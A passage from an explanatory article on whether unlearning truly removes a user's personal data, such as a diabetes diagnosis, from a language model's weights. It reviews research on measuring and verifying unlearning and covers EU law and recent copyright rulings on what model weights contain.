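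Ordinary keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts used distinctive names. If the user has an unusual name, a provider should probably begin by searching the training data for that name near the word "diabetes". A match would show that the model could have learned the diagnosis from that page. An influence score adds an estimate of how much the page mattered, but given these results it would be rash to tell the user that a particular page was responsible.

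### Whether unlearning removes the diagnosis

If the diagnosis is in the weights, the user may ask the provider to remove it. The provider could retrain without the source, but will more likely use unlearning, which adjusts the trained model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the resulting model behaves much like one trained without the data. A model can stop giving the answer and still not meet that standard. The paper shows that further training on harmless data can bring forgotten content back.

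Even after a model loses the ability to recall a fact directly, it can often still infer that fact from related ones, according to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026). If the model forgets the user's diagnosis but still knows that the user wrote a blog about living with an insulin pump, it can infer the diagnosis. The paper proposes finding the facts that support such inferences and removing enough of them to prevent every one. For a person's health, that could mean removing a good deal of harmless information about them.

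Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, looked for remaining knowledge inside the model. They use three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one trained without the data. They copy the activations of the unlearned model into the original, one layer at a time, just before the original has to produce the answer. If the original can still give the answer, the copied activations must contain the information it needs. For each layer they calculate

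share erased = drop with the unlearned model's activations / drop with the retrained model's activations

where "drop" is how much the copying lowers the log of the answer's probability. If the retrained model's activations lower it by 4 and the unlearned model's by 1, the unlearning has erased a quarter of what that layer held. The final score is an average that gives more weight to the layers holding more of the information.

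The researchers tested the score on 30 models trained on a set of facts about invented authors and 30 that weren't. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.97. A common test that compares the wording of a model's answers with the correct ones reached only 0.72, so a provider who relied on it could easily certify a model that still held the information. However, calculating the new score requires a model retrained without the data, and a provider who had one could use it instead of the model being audited.

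Lee and colleagues also review earlier evidence that unlearning hides knowledge. In one study, fine-tuning a model to forget changed how strongly its last layers used some stored information but left that information intact. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reaches a similar view of past research on unlearning dangerous knowledge, where targeted retraining could recover much of what had been unlearned. The evidence suggests that methods that adjust a finished model suppress knowledge rather than remove it, though how much remains depends on the method.

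The user has another problem, which is that they have to take the provider's word for any of this. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, asked whether a provider could offer evidence of a deletion. Their measure compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each token of the user's text:

gap = average of ln(original probability / unlearned probability)

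If the original model gives each token a probability of 0.4 and the unlearned model gives it 0.001, the gap in natural log probability is about 6 per token. The provider's evidence is a large gap on the deleted data and a small one on everything else.

The study tested eleven unlearning methods on four requirements. The model should forget the data, keep its other knowledge, avoid revealing to outsiders that someone had requested a deletion, and give the provider this evidence. No method met all four. Several damaged the model's other knowledge but met the other three requirements.

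Their solution first trains the unlearned model to have a large gap on the deleted data, if it doesn't already. When someone asks a question, the original model drafts an answer and the system measures the gap. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and tries again with the draft's main words blocked. This improved most of the scores, but the original model still writes the answers, and the diagnosis is still in its weights. The evidence shows that a second model gives the user's text a low probability, but it doesn't show that the provider has deleted the text.

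### How the law treats logs and weights

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies have to keep the logs for at least six months. A system that decides which emergency patients to treat first is high-risk, while an ordinary chatbot usually isn't. The Act doesn't generally require logs to contain the full text a model received, so a company could comply and still be unable to rerun the reply about Norway. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until December 2027.

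The main question in privacy law about weights is whether they contain personal data at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data or obtain them through queries, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. Because this standard concerns what people can get out of a model, unlearning that only hid the diagnosis might satisfy it, unless retraining or clever questions could plausibly bring the diagnosis back.

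In November 2025, courts in two copyright cases reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of protected works. In GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics, and the court thought the texts too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. A week earlier, in Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights didn't store or reproduce them.

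Both were first-instance decisions, open to appeal, and the courts applied different laws to different kinds of model. Their findings about the weights could both be correct. The lyrics of a hit song appear on many websites, so a model has many chances to memorise them, whereas most photographs in a huge collection affect the weights only slightly.
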